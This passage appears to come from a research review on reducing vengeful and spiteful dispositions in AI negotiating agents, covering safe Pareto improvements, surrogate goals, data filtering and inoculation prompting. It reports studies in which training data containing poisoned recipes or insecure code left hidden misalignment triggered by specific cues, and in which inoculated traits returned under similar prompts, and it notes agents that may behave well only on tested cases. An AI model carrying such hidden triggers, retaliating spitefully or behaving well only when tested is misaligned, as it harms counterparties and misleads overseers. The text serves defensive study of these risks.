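This makes a vengeful disposition unnecessary as a commitment device, but it requires an enforcer that can hold the deposit and recognise cheating. Cheating is harder to recognise in a contract to negotiate in good faith than in a contract to deliver 100 files. If the enforcer wrongly takes the deposit in 5% of honest deals, an honest partner loses an average of 0.075 units per deal.

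Agents can let a mediator play for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both use it, and defect for the one who uses it if only one does. If one player uses the mediator, the other gets 3 points by using it too and at most 1 by refusing. The mediator still punishes refusal, but it follows a published rule, so neither player can make the punishment harsher in anger.

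Agents that can choose their partners have a third option, which is to leave. An agent that can earn 2 points a round elsewhere does better by leaving a persistent defector than by trading defections for 1 point a round. Leaving doesn't help if the defector is the only supplier of something the agent needs. A developer could add all three options to training games, but these calculations are for ideal players, and an agent that learned to use contracts might also learn to take revenge.

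Binding commitments can also make conflict worse, as in the earlier deadlocks. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done, so the two demands can't both be met.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It reduces the harm when bargaining fails without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair.

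*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

Before playing, the two players commit to a new procedure. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and their commitments determine what they actually do.

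| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they produce the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery in which both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

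Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice was better for a player before is still better. If the players therefore make the same choices as before, both do at least as well in every case, and crashes happen 5/12 as often. Neither player has to predict who would have given way. In randomly generated games, allowing payments like these made such improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

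The players must be able to make binding commitments and pay each other, and they must treat the new game like the old one. Improvements that change the players' incentives can backfire. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games (2024)* studies renegotiation, in which programs bargain as usual and switch to a better outcome if they would otherwise fail to coordinate.

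Making deadlocks less harmful can leave a population worse off. In the earlier population, committed players always demand 6 of 10 units and get nothing when they meet each other, so selection keeps them to a fifth of the population and everyone averages 4.8 units. If a fallback instead gives both players 4 units after a deadlock, committed players earn 6 − 2p on average and flexible players earn 5 − p, where p is the share of committed players. Committed players then earn more at any share below 100%, so selection makes everyone commit and everyone ends up with 4 units.

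DiGiovanni recognises this danger. Other parties may refuse an improvement if they expect it to encourage higher demands, so an agent may have to show that it demands no more than it would have if they hadn't participated. Parties might also insist on different improvements and end up bargaining over those.

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement aimed at threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent leaves a market. Bob could make the agent care just as much about Alice burning her own $100. If Alice then threatened to burn the money instead, the threat would be just as likely to work, but Bob would suffer no harm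 if the agent refused.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models this surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether models gave in to both equally often. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model on suitable responses worked much better, as did using separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation. Fine-tuning the model for the translation step also worked well.

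The surrogate goal sometimes affected behaviour when nobody was making a threat. In scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, the method with separate prompts changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, are also old. The experiment tested only how the threatened agent responds, but a surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent cares about the surrogate.

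These methods reduce the harm that threats and deadlocks cause, but they don't make an agent less vengeful. A threatener that only wants a concession should be willing to threaten the surrogate goal instead, but one that wants its victim to suffer gains nothing from carrying out a surrogate threat, such as burning its own money. Surrogate goals therefore work least well against the most spiteful agents.

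### Filtering and inoculation

To keep a model from learning revenge by imitation, a developer can remove vengeful examples from its training data. Macé and colleagues suggest filtering demonstrations and telling the people who provide them how to behave in disputes. For a negotiating agent, this could mean dropping records of people who gave up a good deal to get even. Removing every act of punishment would be simpler, but the agent would have no examples of how to deter a cheat fairly. Filtering visible acts may also miss subtler signals of the trait, as the experiment with number sequences suggested.

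Diluting bad training examples with good ones can leave misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Even a model trained on 90% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 25% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code. A small amount of vengeful game data could similarly produce a model that seems calm until a situation resembles the game.

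Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but changes the instructions given with them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on Spanish answers written in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained models answered English questions in English but often still used capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make it a general habit.

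To keep a model from becoming punitive, a developer could train it on a vengeful negotiator's records with an instruction to take revenge on cheats, then leave the instruction out when using the model. Ideally, the model would negotiate as skillfully without being vengeful. The method has worked on other broad traits. Telling a model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The instruction has to describe the trait, since irrelevant instructions had little effect.

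Models often keep the trait after inoculation prompting. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against harmful advice. It gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% with the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions can have this effect too, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. In a model inoculated against punishment, even "never take revenge" might trigger the behavior, because it resembles the original instruction.

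Kwon and colleagues also found that prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they produced activations similar to those from training, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than similar wording did. A developer could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test as possible triggers, although the correlation doesn't show that the similarity causes the effect.

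Several 2026 variants try to make the method more reliable. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a clean 5% of examples, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. The rest kept the inoculation prompt. Compared with inoculating everything, this lowered broad misalignment from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on harmful financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for dangerous sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medical advice.

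Some leakage remained. The financial model still scored 28.6 out of 100 for harmful advice under a range of other prompts that didn't request it, compared with 3.9 for a model trained only on clean examples. It also used less of the technical vocabulary that the training was meant to teach. Labelling bad examples as clean made leakage worse. This could be a serious problem for records of punishment, because a fair punisher and a vengeful one may treat a cheat identically, making it hard to tell which records are clean.

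A model may also refuse to act out a trait on request, in which case an inoculation prompt does little. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them during the main training, and then remove them. This suppressed the trait well in three setups with traits that prompts could not bring out, such as hate speech. In separate tests, the simplest version left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. Across all nine setups, versions that kept more of the wanted trait usually suppressed less of the unwanted one, and the results varied too much to show how large the improvement is.

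Most of this work trains models on example answers, whereas an agent usually learns from its score in a game. That difference could matter because, as Riché and colleagues point out, an inoculation prompt can lead a model to try more of the unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning. An instruction to take revenge might therefore produce more vengeful acts that training can reward.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a related method with both example answers and reinforcement learning. They first used invented documents to teach a model that AI systems misbehave only when a special marker is present. They then put the marker in the instructions while training on bad behaviour. With example answers, the rate of risky advice fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and misalignment on other tests fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The method also reduced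 misalignment after reinforcement learning. But it worked no better than ordinary inoculation prompting and didn't work reliably in a smaller and a larger model. Prompts similar to those used in training could also bring the bad behaviour back.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that using many versions of the inoculation prompt helped the wanted trait carry over to ordinary use, but also brought back more of the unwanted trait. An agent trained to punish cheats could therefore regain some of its vengefulness along with its ability to deter them.

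### Would a less vengeful agent be exploited?

One objection to training an agent not to retaliate is that other agents may offer it worse deals if they know it won't. Bargaining theory gives this objection some support, since an ill-tempered responder gets 4 units while a pliable one gets 1. A developer who removes vengefulness from an agent that shares human goals could put it at a disadvantage against agents that don't share those goals.

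Macé and colleagues reply that the change can cause this harm only if other agents notice it and adjust. Rivals may not know what shaped the agent's preferences, or may have made their own commitments before they could find out. The researchers also expect work on spite to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI system the right goals. In that case, people should not want the agent to succeed anyway, even if the change makes it easier to exploit. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

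The reply is weaker when agents can learn about each other. A rival that plays many games against the same agent can test how it responds to a bad offer, and records of past games would let strangers find this out too. Vengefulness is also most useful under these conditions. The point about misaligned systems doesn't help a company whose well-behaved purchasing agent keeps overpaying.

An agent can punish cheating without being spiteful. In repeated games, an agent playing tit-for-tat deters cheats without valuing their losses, and the agents that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment protected themselves from greedy partners. Single encounters and known last rounds are harder because punishment brings the punisher no later gain, so an agent without a taste for revenge cannot credibly threaten it. Such an agent needs a deposit that a cheater would forfeit, an enforcer or another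 partner. Without one of these, being less vengeful may make it worse off.

### What calibrated punishment would look like

A calibrated agent would punish only when doing so is likely to prevent more harm than it causes the agent. It would first try responses that harm it less, such as asking for compensation or withdrawing cooperation. It would choose the smallest punishment likely to work and stop if the offender made amends or the punishment had no effect.

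The penalty should be larger when the offender gained more and, as with the earlier fines for theft, when cheating is harder to detect. An agent that always took everything the offender had would also deter cheating, but it would do great damage whenever it mistook an accident for an offence.

The agent's own loss sets a second limit on how much it should give up to punish. Suppose the agent loses 2 points each round it is cheated, and punishing has a 50% chance of stopping the cheating for up to three rounds. Punishing then saves the agent at most 3 points on average, so it should give up no more than 3 points to punish.

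| Situation | Points saved on average | Most a calibrated agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds remain | 3 | 3 |
| One round remains | 1 | 1 |
| No rounds remain | 0 | 0 |
| The offender never responds to punishment | 0 | 0 |
| The offender has compensated the agent and stopped cheating | 0 | 0 |
| The other player did nothing wrong | 0 | 0 |

A developer could compare an agent with these limits using the design of Liu and colleagues, who combined six divisions of the points with ten amounts the punisher had to give up, and presented all 60 cases in random order. If the developer replaced the divisions with the situations in the table, the test would show how many points the agent will give up to punish in each one. A well-calibrated agent will give up to about 3 points when three rounds remain and none in the last round. An agent that will give up 5 points in both has a retaliatory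 disposition, and one that won't give up even 1 point with three rounds left is too easy to exploit.

Teo used two measures that would help in group games. The first is how the punishment a member receives changes with its contribution. The second is whether agents that receive more punishment in one round punish more in the next, which can reveal retaliation only if the agents know who punished them. The developer should also compare agents that were punished fairly with agents that were punished unfairly, since an agent that retaliates against fair punishment is defending its cheating.

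The partners should include weaker agents as well as copies of the agent, because copies may cooperate too well to provoke any punishment. The prompts should range from ordinary work messages to ones that produce activations like those in the training game. Macé and colleagues also propose searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them. Developers should reserve some of those inputs for testing, or the agent may learn to behave well only on the cases it has seen.
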